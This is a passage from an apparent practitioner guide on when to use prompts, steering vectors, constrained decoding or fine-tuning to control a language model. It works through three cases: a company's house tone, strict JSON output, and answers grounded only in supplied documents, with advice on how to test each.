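A week-long project got a similar result on a small scale with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that chooses features from a written request. Across ten goals and two Llama models, combining a prompt with Auto Steer produced the strongest behavior but less coherent answers than the prompt alone.

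This evidence supports adding a steering vector of moderate strength when a prompt has the right effect but too weakly. It gives less support for adding one to a large chat model that already follows the prompt well.

### Three common cases

Each case below needs test requests that are not used to adjust the method, and the unsteered model should answer them too. Two hundred requests are enough to reveal large differences. With that many, if a method's true success rate is 95 percent, the measured rate will usually fall between 92 and 98 percent.

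#### A company's house tone

The company should start with a system prompt that describes the tone and includes about three sample answers. Its editors can then compare the model's answers with human-written ones without knowing which is which. They should also check the facts, since asking for a tone can distort them, and include some answers from late in long conversations, where system prompts tend to have less influence.

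The next step depends on the editors' complaints. If they can say which rule an answer breaks, the rule belongs in the prompt. If they consistently prefer the human answers but can't explain why after two or three revisions, the company has a reason to fine-tune on its own best writing, much as one would to imitate an author.

If the tone is right but too faint, and the model is open, a steering vector at low strength is worth trying first. Newer activation methods may be good enough to replace the prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, although prompting still did better on AXBENCH's topics. If the tone starts out right but fades in long conversations, repeating the instruction is the easiest fix, and context distillation is an option if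 that fails.

#### A strict output format

If a program needs every answer as JSON with four named fields, the prompt should state the format and show one valid answer. A short script should check each output and ask the model to try again if the check fails. The developer should measure the share of answers that pass on the first attempt and after one retry, and separately check whether the field values are correct.

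If 5 percent of first attempts fail at random, one retry reduces failures to 0.25 percent. If many more than that still fail after the retry, the same requests are probably failing each time, and further retries won't help much. The next step is constrained decoding, in which a program changes the token scores to block every token that would break the format. This can guarantee valid JSON if the answer isn't cut off, but not correct values.

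Some rules, such as making each sentence longer than the last, are hard to enforce one token at a time. If the model keeps breaking such a rule and a program can check whether it was followed, fine-tuning with that check as a reward is reasonable. Steering vectors are a poor choice here, as Heyman and Vandeputte found with IFEval.

#### Answers restricted to supplied documents

Here the developer should start with retrieval and a prompt that tells the model to answer only from the documents, quote the supporting sentence and say when the documents don't contain the answer. It's also worth testing the same documents without the instruction, because a similar instruction made Llama-3-8B less accurate on one set of questions.

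A single accuracy figure would hide the important failures. The test should report separate results for four kinds of question:

- the document agrees with what the model learned in training
- the document contradicts it
- no document contains the answer
- two documents disagree

When an answer is wrong, the developer should first check whether the right passage was in the prompt. If it wasn't, the search needs fixing, and steering the model won't help. If the passage was there but the model still answered from memory, and the documents are reliable, the developer can fine-tune the model on questions paired with documents or, with an open model, try a steering vector that makes it favor the passage. The developer should keep either change only if it reduces these errors without making the model worse on the other three kinds of question.
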